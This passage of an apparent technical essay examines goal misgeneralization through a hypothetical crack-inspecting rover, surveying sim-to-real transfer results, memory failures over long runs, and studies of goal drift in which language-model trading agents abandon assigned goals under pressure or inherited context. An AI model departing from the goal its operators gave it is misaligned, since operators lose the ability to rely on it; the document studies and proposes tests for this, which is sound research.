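- **It goes straight to the crack at panel 11.** This favours the intended goal over row ends and posts. If training already included mid-row cracks, the rover may have learned only those particular cases. The test farms should therefore contain combinations that training left out, such as cracks copied from photographs of real hail damage.
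- **It goes to the row end and never photographs the crack, but passes the ability check.** This is goal misgeneralization. The post conflict then shows whether the rover was seeking the row end or the post.
- **It goes to the row end and fails the ability check.** The tester cannot yet tell what its goal is. The designers have to repair its vision or driving and repeat the test.
- **It visits the row end first and then the crack.** The goal may be right, with a leftover attraction to row ends. The tester should run whole simulated months after hail to see whether the detours make the rover miss its 30-day limit.
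- **It stops, wanders or takes blurred pictures of the crack.** This is a capability failure if a planner can complete the same trial.

When there is nothing to find, the rover may photograph intact panels at the row end, so a large number of photographs from the real farm would not be a sign of success. Photographing intact panels does not by itself prove that the rover has the wrong goal, because the training reward neither gave nor took away points for it.

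The hardest result to interpret is a mixture, such as 60% of trials to the crack and 40% to the row end. The rover might waver between the two goals in every trial, or it might choose correctly in good light and always choose the row end when the lens is dusty. Both would give the same total, but the second rover would get worse as dust built up. The tester should therefore repeat the conflict in matched trials that differ only in dust, glare or distance, to find the condition that changes the choice. Finding the crack's position encoded in the rover's network with a probe would not show that the rover pursues the crack, since π0.5 located moved objects and still usually reached for their old places.

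## What a successful transfer to hardware shows about the goal

The designers will want to see the rover work on real ground before they leave it on the solar farm. Several teams have recently moved policies from a simulator to real machines, two of them in orbit, without further training. These results are the closest counterparts to the rover's first days on the farm. They are good evidence that skills can transfer to hardware, but much weaker evidence about learned goals, because most of these policies never had to learn what to aim for.

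### A satellite controller trained only in simulation

InnoCube is a 4.2 kg German research satellite that went into orbit in January 2025. It turns using three internal motor-driven flywheels called reaction wheels. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite rotates in the other. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual control formula with a small neural network. Once a second, the network receives the satellite's rotation rates, the wheel speeds and the attitude error, which is the rotation that still separates the satellite from its target orientation. It then outputs a torque for each wheel.

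The network learned entirely in simulation. The team gave it random target attitudes, varied the satellite's moments of inertia (its resistance to turning about each axis) by up to 15%, and added sensor noise based on recordings from a test model in a vacuum chamber. The network received the highest reward within about 1 degree of the target, a smaller reward for moving closer to it, and a penalty for moving away.

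The first orbital test took place on 30 October 2025, during a pass over a ground station. The network brought the error below 1 degree on every axis in 114 seconds and kept it there for the remaining 276 seconds of the record. It had never trained with the limits used in the test. The operators had tightened the safety rules shortly beforehand, so the software capped the wheels at 1,000 rpm or less, whereas the simulated wheels could reach 16,400 rpm.

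After that flight, the team retrained the network in simulation to stay within the new limits, including a maximum rotation rate of 20 degrees per second. This took a billion one-second steps, or about 32 years of simulated flight. In two series of tests in December, the retrained network settled within 1 degree in all 13 manoeuvres. The real wheels had faults that the simulator did not include. They did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting, sometimes stuck at low speeds, and gave speed readings that jumped by more than 150 rpm. The main drawback was slower settling. In one series of seven manoeuvres, the satellite took an average of 66 seconds to settle, compared with 34 seconds in simulation.

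The satellite's existing controller met the 1-degree standard in only 5 of the 13 manoeuvres. But its designers had built it for much looser requirements and had not retuned it after launch, so the comparison is unfair, and Djebko and colleagues do not present it as a fair one.

Safety and power constraints limited each experiment to 15 minutes, about 1/100,000 of the length of the rover's mission. The December flights also benefited from corrective feedback, since engineers had watched an earlier version fly, changed its reward and uploaded a replacement. Only the October flight tested a policy that engineers had not revised after an earlier flight.

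The error of less than 1 degree is also a measured error. The satellite has no star tracker, and the experiments did not use its sun sensors, so the software estimated the attitude by adding up the rotation rates from the gyroscopes. If a gyroscope reads 0.02 degrees per second too high, about the typical bias the team simulated for one axis, the satellite turns by 5.5 degrees in 276 seconds while the measured error stays at zero. A relative measurement is enough to test control alone, which is what Djebko and colleagues wanted to do, but the flights don't show whether the policy's goal is to point at the target or to keep the measured error small. No policy could do better with the same inputs, so any such drift would be a limit on capability, not goal misgeneralization.

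### A flying robot and a reasoning model

Astrobee is a cube-shaped NASA robot, about 30 cm wide, that uses fans to fly inside the International Space Station. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that replaced the part of Astrobee's software that decides how hard to push and turn. Like the satellite's network, it received its target as errors to reduce, in this case in position and orientation.

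The simulated training had 22 levels of increasing difficulty. On the first, the goal was always the same point, half a metre away. Later levels moved the goal by up to 1.5 m along each axis. They also changed the robot's mass by up to 1.5 kg from its normal 9.1 kg, because the team did not know whether it would carry a payload. In simulation, the resulting policy reached its goal in about 92% of tests, compared with about 10% for a policy trained without the levels. On the Station, the robot undocked, rotated, moved and docked again. When undocking, it stopped short of the half-metre mark but within the 10 cm tolerance.

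In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the model its goal in words. They started from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model that reasons in text before it answers. In each round, the model receives camera images and the position of the robot's arms, reasons about the task and outputs the next movement of the grippers. They trained it on simulated tabletop tasks without human demonstrations, using a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise.

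In November 2026, Tang and colleagues reported 30 trials on a real two-armed robot that the model had never controlled. The tasks were to pick up a named object or to push three blocks into a row. The trained model succeeded in 18 trials and the original model in none. The trained model's 12 failures look like failures of capability. In six, it used up its 25 rounds; in three, it left the blocks out of line; in two, it knocked the object over; and in one, a tennis ball rolled away.

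Each new camera image also gave the model evidence that the task was unfinished, because according to its prompt, the episode ends automatically as soon as the task is done. On the real farm, the rover will have no such evidence when it has missed a crack.

In *Real-to-sim-to-real* (2026), the company World Labs describes how it copies a real workplace into a simulator, then trains policies there on many variations of the task. On each of five tasks, including threading a power cord around a refrigerator and moving test tubes, a policy trained only in simulation controlled a real robot for one hour without intervention.

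### Longer runs

Other robots have run for much longer, but with different training or more help. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval*, built stations that test policies on robot arms around the clock. After each trial, a vision model judges whether the policy succeeded, and a separate policy or script resets the scene. The team scored two policies, which had learned from demonstrations on real robots, on three tasks. They repeated the tests two months later, after about 200 hours of operation, and no score changed by more than 3 successes in 50.

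This is good evidence that the stations give repeatable results, but it does not show that a policy can run for two months. The weights were frozen, and each trial lasted less than two minutes and began from a freshly reset scene. Repeatable scores can also be low. OpenVLA put an eggplant in a basket in 4 of 50 trials the first time and in 1 of 50 the second. In one series of tests, scores fell after about eight hours of continuous use. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to overheated motors and now rest the arms for 20 minutes every six hours. A separate 24-hour run needed three human interventions.

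In the longest espresso run, reported in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), Physical Intelligence's successor to π0.5 made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. The policy also folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours nonstop. It learned from demonstrations and then from practice on real robots, where people labelled each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. The team used these records to train a second network to estimate how close the robot was to finishing, then trained the policy to favour actions that improved on that estimate. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. That reliability came from a kind of corrective feedback that the rover will lack.

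STRANDS, the project with 104 days of autonomous operation, is mainly of historical interest. In *The STRANDS Project* (2016), Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues report that this total combines 43 runs in offices and a care home, the longest lasting 28 days. The robots used engineered software for navigation and scheduling, with components that kept learning about their surroundings. When a robot bumped into something, it asked people nearby to push it free. The robots made 325 such recovery attempts in the two 2015 deployments, and help from people on site did not count as ending a run.

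Hawes and colleagues point out that a robot can easily achieve a long lifetime by doing nothing, so they also measured the share of permitted time the robots spent on tasks. This ranged from 18% to 54% across the four deployments. Neither measure shows how well the robots did those tasks.

| System | Duration | Training source | Feedback available | How the goal was supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
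| LeLaR | Up to 15 minutes per experiment | Simulation | Measured error every second; retraining after the first flight | Target attitude, as an error to reduce |
| Astrobee | Not stated | Simulation | Measured errors of position and orientation | Target position and orientation, as errors to reduce |
| Tang and colleagues' model | Up to 25 rounds per trial | General pretraining, then simulation | Camera images and arm positions; a prompt that says the episode ends on success | Written instruction |
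| World Labs' policies | 1 hour per task | Simulation | No intervention during the hour | Not stated |
| AutoEval's policies | About 200 hours over two months, in trials of under two minutes | Real demonstrations | Camera images; automatic resets; people on call | Written instruction |
| π∗0.6 | 13 hours | Real demonstrations and practice | Success labels and human corrections during training | Written instruction, after practice on the same task |
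| STRANDS | 28 days at most; 104 days in total | Engineered software that learned on site | Its own records; help from people nearby | Scheduled tasks, each with a place and a time |
| The rover | 1,095 days | Simulation | On-board sensors only | Not supplied; the policy must learn it from the reward |

The policies trained only in simulation ran for an hour or less, where the duration is known. The systems that ran for longer had learned from real-world experience, and some had people nearby to help. None of these systems was both trained like the rover and as isolated, and none had to learn its goal from a reward alone and then pursue it unaided for months.

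### From "it transferred" to "its goal is robust"

Djebko and colleagues write that their controller transferred successfully, "achieving its goal even when faced with the in-orbit discrepancies". They mean the commanded attitude, and they make no claim about goal misgeneralization. But a reader could easily take such a result as evidence that training in simulation produces robust goals. That inference needs five premises:

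1. The policy did its task on the real machine without further training.
2. The real conditions differed from the simulated ones.
3. In some of those conditions, pursuing a proxy goal would have led to visibly different behaviour.
4. The policy had to learn from its training which outcome to pursue.
5. The conditions of the trial were representative of the whole deployment.

The October flight clearly supports the first two. The network worked without further training, on wheels that behaved differently from the simulated ones and under limits it had never encountered. The fifth fails for every policy in the table for a three-year deployment, because a 15-minute experiment doesn't include worn parts, changes of season or gradual shifts in the task.

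The main objection is to the other two premises. The satellite and Astrobee received their targets as inputs, so their networks learned how to reach a target but not which target to choose. The designers also varied physical properties such as inertia and mass, which do not affect where the target is. Success under those variations shows robust capability, but it does not test whether a policy that had to learn its goal would have learned the right one.

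Suppose the satellite had no target input and instead had to learn from its reward to photograph wildfires. If every simulated fire burned in a forest, "point at forests" would be a proxy goal. Even if training varied the satellite's inertia by 15% or 50%, every fire would still be in a forest. The trained network might handle the sticking wheels and point the camera to within 1 degree of a forest where nothing was burning, while a fire spread across nearby grassland. A test flight over burning forests would not reveal that the network had learned to point at forests instead of fires.

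A calculation for the rover shows how lopsided the evidence from a field trial can be. Suppose the engineers watch it for a week on a real farm where 20 panels are cracked, and that each crack has a 95% chance of being at a row end. Consider three rovers:

- A capable rover with the intended goal photographs each crack with probability 0.98. It photographs all 20 with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.
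- An equally capable rover that visits only row ends must also find every crack at a row end. Its chance is (0.95 × 0.98)²⁰, or about 24%.
- A clumsy rover with the intended goal photographs each crack with probability 0.5. Its chance is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million.

A perfect score is therefore about 700,000 times more likely from the capable rover than from the clumsy one, but only 2.8 times more likely from a capable rover with the intended goal than from one that seeks row ends. The week of work almost proves that the rover is capable but leaves its goal in doubt. The engineers could easily make the trial a better test of the goal by first moving ten of the cracked panels to the middle of the rows, because a rover that visits only row ends would miss all ten.

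The field's usual criteria do not require such a step. The survey *Physical AI* judges sustained robot work by its robustness, efficiency, safety and autonomy. A rover that drives to the wrong panels could do well on efficiency, safety and autonomy, and it would also look robust as long as the cracks stayed at the row ends.

### What transfer results do support

The best reply to this objection is that randomization sometimes does remove a proxy, and that an explicit goal leaves the policy less to infer. Astrobee's training shows both. On the first level, the goal never moved, so a policy could have ignored its error inputs and learned to fly to that one point. On the last levels, the goal could be anywhere in a cube 3 m across, with a volume of 27 m³. The tolerance for success was 10 cm, and a sphere of that radius has a volume of about 0.0042 m³. A policy that always flew to the same point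 would therefore succeed about once in 6,400 attempts, even if orientation did not matter. To get a good reward, the policy had to use its error inputs.

Physical or visual randomization can have the same effect when the varied property is a proxy for the goal. If the row ends in the rover's simulator were also its brightest places, "go where the light is good" would earn many points. Randomizing the light across the farm would remove that proxy, but "go to the row end" would remain. The effect depends on designers varying the feature independently of the goal, whether or not they think of it as physical. World Labs' method has a corresponding risk, because a faithful copy of a workplace also copies its accidental regularities, such as test tubes that always start in the left-hand rack, unless the variations include moving them. The company does vary the arrangement and appearance of objects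 and the clutter around them.

The rover's designers could make its goal explicit by giving it a fixed route past all 5,000 panels, instead of letting the learned policy decide where to look. To pass each panel once every 30 days, the rover would have to visit about 167 a day. The policy would receive the position of the next panel as an error to reduce, much as Astrobee did, so a preference for row ends would have little influence on the route. The designers would then have fewer learned choices to test. However, the rover would have to drive more than if it started its search where cracks are common, and the learned component that recognizes cracks could still mistake cable shadows for them.

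Supplying a goal helps only if training makes the policy use it. In the LIBERO experiments, robot policies often ignored clear instructions when the layout alone had identified the task during training. The satellite's network had to use its goal, because its targets were random and no other input could indicate which way to turn.

Tang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this point, although it comes from simulation. They tested a version of their model trained only on LIBERO, where layout was available as a proxy. It succeeded in 74.4% of episodes on the original tasks, 57.4% when given a different task in a familiar scene, and 57.5% when the positions of objects were swapped. They list π0.5 at 0.75% on the changed tasks. Faulty test instructions may have lowered that figure, but a run with correct instructions still reached only 26%, less than half their model's score.

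The result also appears to hold in LIBERO-Object. The published averages imply that the model succeeded in at least two thirds of the episodes with a changed task or swapped positions, even assuming it never failed when the researchers reworded the instruction or restyled the objects. The reasoning model therefore usually followed its instruction in the kind of scene where other policies had ignored theirs.

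Tang and colleagues suggest that their model kept its original ability to interpret instructions and scenes, and that reinforcement learning taught it to act on them. Imitation training may instead have taught π0.5 to associate each scene with a movement. The two models also differ in size and pretraining, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. Still, it shows that a policy can be trained among strong proxies for the goal and mostly follow the stated goal. The 30 trials on the real robot add little evidence for this, because they were not designed to make the instruction conflict with a familiar task.

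### Why better transfer can make a wrong goal more costly

A rover that transfers badly gets stuck or takes blurred pictures in its first week, while the engineers are still on site and can take it home. If the rover transfers well but has the wrong goal, it passes the trial and the engineers leave. The skills that helped it pass then keep it working for longer. A rover that can compensate for worn wheels may spend three years visiting the wrong panels, whereas a less robust one would have broken down after a few months.

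In the real-robot trials by Tang and colleagues, learning to grasp objects made a new mistake possible. The untrained model never picked up the wrong object because it never picked up anything. The version trained only on LIBERO succeeded in 7 of 30 trials, and in one of its failures it picked up the wrong object, though it may have misperceived the scene.

A simple model shows how transfer and the risk of a wrong goal combine. Let t be the probability that a policy from the simulator works capably on the real farm, and suppose the designers deploy only policies that do. Suppose also that one capable policy in five seeks row ends, and that the field trial does not reveal this. Let B be the benefit of a rover with the intended goal and D the damage from one that seeks row ends. The expected value of the project is then

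t × (0.8B − 0.2D)

If better training raises t from 0.3 to 0.95, the chance of deploying a good rover rises from 24% to 76%, and the chance of deploying one with the wrong goal rises from 6% to 19%. If D is less than four times B, the bracket is positive and better transfer raises the project's expected value. If D is more than four times B, better transfer increases the expected loss.

If a machine would only waste its time, D is small and better transfer is worthwhile. But successful transfer can raise D. If the rover drives so well that the farm's owners cancel the yearly inspection by technicians, cracks in the middle of the rows may go unrepaired for three years. Raising t does not change the limit, which is still D at four times B. If the designers instead reduce the share of capable policies with the wrong goal from one in five to one in fifty, the project remains worthwhile until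 D reaches 49 times B.

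## Running for longer than any training episode

A week's trial on a real farm leaves 1,088 days of the rover's mission untested. Running for longer can change how the rover behaves, even if no part wears out, its weights stay frozen and it saves no lasting notes. The farm can reach conditions that no training episode lasted long enough to reach. The policy's memory can also come to hold values or records that it never held in training. The first effect has been clearly demonstrated in a small game. Most evidence on the second comes from language models, so applying it to a rover requires more care.

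### Phases that training episodes never reached

In Monster Gridworld, a game by Shah and colleagues, an agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Apples earn one point each and shields earn none. The agent loses a point when a monster catches it, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn, so it can't rely on outrunning them. The best strategy is to collect mainly shields while monsters remain, then mainly apples.

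The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and then tested all of them for 200 steps. Every agent trained for at least three billion steps, by which time its performance had levelled off, so the 25-step agents did not lack practice. In the longer test, the 25-step agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples.

Some monsters are almost always left during the first 25 steps, so "prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" lead to nearly the same moves. The reward was correct and gave nothing for collecting shields, but a policy that always preferred them lost very little reward in 25 steps. This is the earlier problem of rare distinguishing levels, except that the distinguishing situations come late in an episode. The agents still took some apples, so they ended up somewhere between the two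 goals.

The 100-step agents behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents, although the test lasted twice as long as the 100-step agents' training episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. Training episodes therefore don't have to last as long as the deployment, provided they include its phases.

The rover's farm has such phases too. Suppose it starts with 100 cracks, 95 of them at row ends, and one new crack forms each day, with a 95% chance of being at a row end. A rover that visits only row ends and photographs up to ten cracks a day will clear the initial backlog there in about eleven days. By day 100, about ten unphotographed cracks remain in the middle of rows and about one at a row end. The share of unphotographed cracks at row ends has fallen from 95% to 9%, although new cracks still form in the same places. If every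 training day starts on a fresh farm, the policy trains only on first-day conditions.

The designers can fix this without three-year episodes. They can run the current policy through simulated months without training it, save the farm's state on random dates, and start some training days from these saved states. They would have to repeat this as training goes on, because a better rover leaves the farm in a different state.

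The agent's late shield-collecting may not be entirely due to the missing monsters. Its network appears to have included a recurrent memory, like the network Shah and colleagues used for CoinRun, and training never ran that memory past step 25. Starting the agent trained on 25-step episodes with an empty memory on a grid without monsters would show whether their absence alone explains the behavior.

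### Memory states outside the training range

A recurrent policy carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A version with a single number shows how this can go wrong:

hₜ = a hₜ₋₁ + xₜ

Here x is the new input, and a, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly old inputs fade. If h starts at 0 and every input is 1, then after t steps h equals (1 − aᵗ)/(1 − a). The rover makes about 900 decisions a day. With a = 0.99, h levels off at 100 well before evening, so a one-day episode covers its whole range. With a = 0.999, h has reached only 594 by evening and is still rising towards 1,000. A policy that tracks something slow, like wear, needs memory that fades this slowly, and a short episode misses much of its range.

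In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) propose the unexplored states hypothesis to explain why recurrent models can fail on sequences longer than those they were trained on. A recurrent model usually starts each training sequence with a hidden state of zero, so it learns to use only the states that arise within the training length. If longer sequences produce different states, the model has not been trained to use them and may perform badly. In one small version of Mamba-2, a recurrent language model trained on sequences of 2,048 positions, the spread of the hidden state's values almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192.

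Two other findings fit the hypothesis. Models that failed on long texts relied too heavily on the very first words, as if they had specialized in states from the beginning of a sequence. One model could handle long texts early in training but lost the ability after more training on short sequences, as one would expect if it was overfitting to a narrow set of states.

The researchers then gave three sizes of Mamba-2 a little extra training, 100 steps, with different starting states:

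| Starting state | Effect on texts of up to 32,000 tokens (word pieces) |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | Slight improvement in the smallest model only |
| Random numbers with the mean and spread of real final states | Large improvement in the two smaller models; the largest still failed |
| Final state from a different text | All three models worked |
| Final state from the previous part of the same text | All three models worked |

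The third method is state passing. After 500 steps of it, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens worked on sequences of 128,000. The improvement came from training with realistic states. Large values in the hidden state were not the problem, since the values were larger at nearly every position after state passing. One sequence in ten still started from zero so that the models could also handle an empty memory.

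A model can run stably on long sequences but retain their content poorly. In a copying task with sequences three times the longest training length, state passing raised the share of characters copied correctly from 27% to only 47%.

These results support the idea that memory itself can fail beyond the training length, but they come from experiments on text. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu assume that the inputs stay statistically similar as a sequence goes on, which is reasonable for text but not for a rover, whose actions change its inputs. And since the models only predicted text or retrieved information from it, the experiments measure a capability and don't show whether an unfamiliar hidden state would make a rover wander or drive skilfully to the wrong panel.

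State passing is easy to adapt to control. The designers are already saving farms from long simulated runs, so they can save the policy's hidden state with each one. The two should stay together, since a memory from day 400 makes little sense on a fresh farm. A reinforcement learning method called R2D2 already trains from stored hidden states. Its main difficulty, as *PIRLNav* (2023) describes it, is that a state stored by an old version of the network may differ from the one the current version would produce. R2D2 reduces this mismatch by running the current network over the start of each stored sequence before learning from the rest, which requires more computation and tuning.

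There is also some direct evidence from control, and it is more encouraging. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained recurrent policies on mazes and Procgen games and let them repeat a task for many episodes without clearing their memory. The hidden states settled into closed loops, and when the researchers disturbed the memory or the environment, the loops soon recovered. To measure this, they ran pairs of copies that differed by a tiny disturbance δ and calculated the average of

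log(δₜ₊₁ / δₜ)

over 1,000 steps. A negative average means that the disturbance dies out. It was consistently negative for trained policies and positive for untrained ones. An average of −0.01, for instance, would shrink a disturbance to less than 0.005% of its original size over 1,000 steps.

However, Li and colleagues attribute the loops to the resets. Each new episode returns the agent to the same starting conditions, which regularly pulls its memory back into the same cycle. The rover has a daily rhythm of sunrise and charging, but the farm never returns to its state on the first morning. Stability also doesn't protect against a wrong goal, since a policy could recover from every disturbance and then go back to visiting the row ends.

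Other policies can remember a single fact for a very long time. *ELMUR* (2025) describes a policy with an added memory. The policy saw a cue at the start of a corridor and had to act on it at the end. It trained on short sequences but succeeded every time in corridors of up to a million steps, about as many decisions as the rover makes in three years. The rover also has to replace old facts with new ones, which is harder. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this in a chain of corridors, where an agent with a standard recurrent memory only partly succeeded when the corridors were longer than in training.

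### From near goals to distant ones

A policy that has only practised short tasks can sometimes do long ones. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this is possible for policies that receive a goal as an input, such as a place to reach. Their proof needs three conditions:

- The policy chooses its actions by a distance d that obeys the triangle inequality, d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g), for any start s, waypoint w and goal g. The distance may differ by direction, as it does between driving uphill and downhill.
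- The policy takes the same action towards a distant goal as it would towards a waypoint on the best route there. Myers and colleagues call this planning invariance.
- The policy already acts optimally for every goal closer than some distance c, from every possible starting state.

The proof starts with a goal nearly 2c away, which has a waypoint about halfway. The third condition guarantees that the policy can reach the waypoint optimally. The second condition guarantees that it heads for the final goal in the same way as for the waypoint, so it starts out correctly. Repeating the argument extends the result from 2c to 4c, 8c and so on.

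In practice, success falls each time the distance to the goal doubles. Let η be the share of success that remains after each doubling. Going from one day to three years takes about ten doublings. With η = 0.8, roughly the best value that Myers and colleagues found in a simple navigation task, success would fall to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Keeping it at 90% would require η = 0.99. Myers and colleagues point out that once η reaches 0.5, the success rates summed over all distances grow without limit, but a mission of fixed length depends on the success rate at that length. On a simulated four-legged robot trained with goals up to 10 m away, none of their methods generalized perfectly.

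The third condition is the hardest for the rover to meet. Myers and colleagues assume that training has covered every state the policy will encounter, and they do not address generalization to completely new states, which a long deployment is likely to produce. Their policies are also given the goal, so the theorem cannot be used to predict which goal a policy learns from a reward. The theorem would apply best to the design with a fixed route past all 5,000 panels, where the rover only ever has to aim for a nearby panel.

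### Goal drift in language-model agents

Before each action, a language-model agent reads its whole context, which contains its instructions, observations and past actions. The context grows as the agent runs, but the weights stay the same. Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure, during operation, from the goal it was given.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a stock-trading simulation. The agent had instructions either to maximize profits or to minimize a portfolio's carbon emissions, and the available stocks forced it to choose between the two. In one experiment, emails and news articles pushed it towards the other goal for 30 steps, without ordering it to switch. In another, the agent first had to pursue profits as a means to an end, for up to 64 steps, and then return to cutting emissions. The second experiment resembles Monster Gridworld,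 where the agent had to stop collecting an item once it was no longer useful.

The researchers scored drift against a run without pressure. If φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal, then

drift through action = φ(baseline) − φ(test), or 0 if this is negative

A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. A second score, for drift through inaction, measures how much the agent still holds of the stocks it should have sold.

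They tested four models from 2024 on 20 random versions of each set-up. Under pressure and with a plain statement of the goal, drift through action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was cutting emissions. Firmer instructions to ignore every other goal removed most of this drift, but they were not enough when the agent had to switch goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, and it drifted only slightly through inaction, even after more than 90,000 tokens. All the models were worse at selling old holdings than at making the right new purchases.

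To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token. Most of the drift disappeared, so length alone did not explain it. When they instead replaced the agent's past replies with meaningless text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents imitate the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

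*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the profit experiment with seven newer models or variants from the GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families, using ten random versions. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted in 30 steps, whereas GPT-4o mini did. The researchers then had the newer models continue for ten steps from a context in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually seemed to identify the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

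When given a longer context from GPT-4o mini that included a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the other models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. Some of this drift may come from misunderstanding the task rather than from a change of goal. GPT-5-mini, for example, recovered reliably only when the instructions explicitly counted stocks it already held as part of the full budget.

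An agent's own history can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profits for 15 steps, then rewrote the original instruction to call for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while the GPT and Gemini models switched. The effect of an inherited context also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room where the agent only had to sort a queue of patients, most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini.

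These agents' goal is a sentence in the context, which later text can contradict or outweigh, whereas any goal the rover has learned is in its weights. Arike and colleagues say that their experiments do not cover goals acquired through training. The closest equivalent would be a rover that adapts by remembering where it has found cracks. After months of visiting row ends, its memory would be full of row ends, and it might treat this as evidence about where cracks are. That would closely resemble inherited drift, but these experiments can't show whether it would happen.

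### Forgetting, accumulated error and sudden breakdown

An agent can depart from its goal late in a run because it has lost information it needs, even if its goal has not gradually changed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no figures, but the finding suggests that some apparent drift is a failure of memory, which training can reduce.

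Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tried to distinguish an agent that abandons its plan from one that keeps the plan but applies it to the wrong object. When he removed the ordinary software that stored the plan outside the model, abandonment rose from 0 to 100% of the steps he could score. Errors about the object stayed at zero, but this result is less informative because other software already prevented them. The comparison used three runs per condition in one game. He could not score one of the runs for abandonment, and the agent never completed a level.

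Mistakes can also build up, as in the earlier calculation for a fifty-step procedure. That calculation assumed the same chance of success at every step, but the chance may fall over time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found such a fall in a simple task where models looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total. To separate the effect of a long history from the effect of errors in it, the researchers edited the models' past answers. The largest models remained almost perfect after 100 correct answers, but they made more errors when that history contained errors. Qwen3 models that had learned to reason before answering did not have this problem, and removing the earlier history helped models that answered directly.

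The timing of a change is another clue, though a weak one. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how 23 models answer questions during real programming sessions. They copied the context at a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded it so the question could not affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless text of the same length. In 17 of the models, the usual assistant manner weakened by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The change was often present at the first measurement and did not keep growing. This result concerns style rather than goals, but it shows that a difference between day 1 and day 400 of a deployment may have appeared on day 2.

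*Drift No More?* (2025) likewise found that models' departures from expected behaviour levelled off during conversations, and that reminders of the goal reduced them. Other failures are abrupt. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes tests of models managing a simulated vending-machine business. The models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a loop from which it rarely recovers. These breakdowns show no clear link to how full the context is. Averaging over many runs would make these sudden breakdowns look like slow decay.

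### A test that tells the causes apart

A simulator can save the farm and the rover's memory separately, so the designers can recombine them. Suppose the rover does badly on day 400 of a simulated mission. The designers make four copies, run each for another 30 days with the same weather, and count what share of the waiting cracks each photographs. The figures are invented. The last column uses the rover from the earlier example, which had visited only row ends from the start.

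| Memory | Farm | Result if the memory is at fault | Result if a wrong goal has come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 400 | Day 400 | 10% | 4% |
| Reset | Day 400 | 95% | 4% |
| Day 400 | Day 1 | 10% | 95% |
| Reset | Day 1 | 95% | 95% |

The reset in the second row is the most useful test, because it clears the policy's state and leaves the world unchanged. If the rover recovers, something in its memory was causing the problem. If it doesn't, the designers should look at the farm and at what the weights make the rover do there. The 25-step agents in Monster Gridworld would presumably keep collecting shields after the reset, while an agent that had inherited drift would have lost the history it was imitating.

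The reset alone does not give a full diagnosis. Several causes need a second check:

| What the rover does | Second check | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Skilfully pursues something else until the reset | It behaved correctly in the same conflict test earlier in the run | Goal drift |
| Wanders or freezes until the reset | Memories of the same age from other runs cause the same trouble | Capability failure from unexplored memory states |
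| Repeats work or misses rows, even after the reset | Supplying the lost record restores its performance | Forgetting |
| Acts on a false record, such as a wrong map | Correcting the record without shortening it restores its performance | Accumulated error in memory |
| Does badly even after the reset | A planner starting from the same farm does badly too | Accumulated damage to the rover or the farm |
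| Skilfully goes to row ends, even after the reset | It makes the same choice in a conflict test on day 1 | Wrong goal revealed late |

The conflict test in the first and last rows puts a crack in one direction and a row end in the other. The designers should run it on copies, as Ding and colleagues did with their questions, so that it leaves no trace in the rover's memory. If the rover had a wrong goal from the start, the test would have the same outcome on day 1 as on day 400, even though the rover's ordinary results were excellent on day 1.

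Resetting the rover's memory can mislead in either direction. It also deletes useful knowledge, such as how the ground responds to braking, so the rover should have a day to relearn it before scoring starts. An empty memory on an old farm may be an unfamiliar combination, unless training included it. The designers can check by also testing the rover with a memory from a healthy run that has spent only a day on a farm of the same age.

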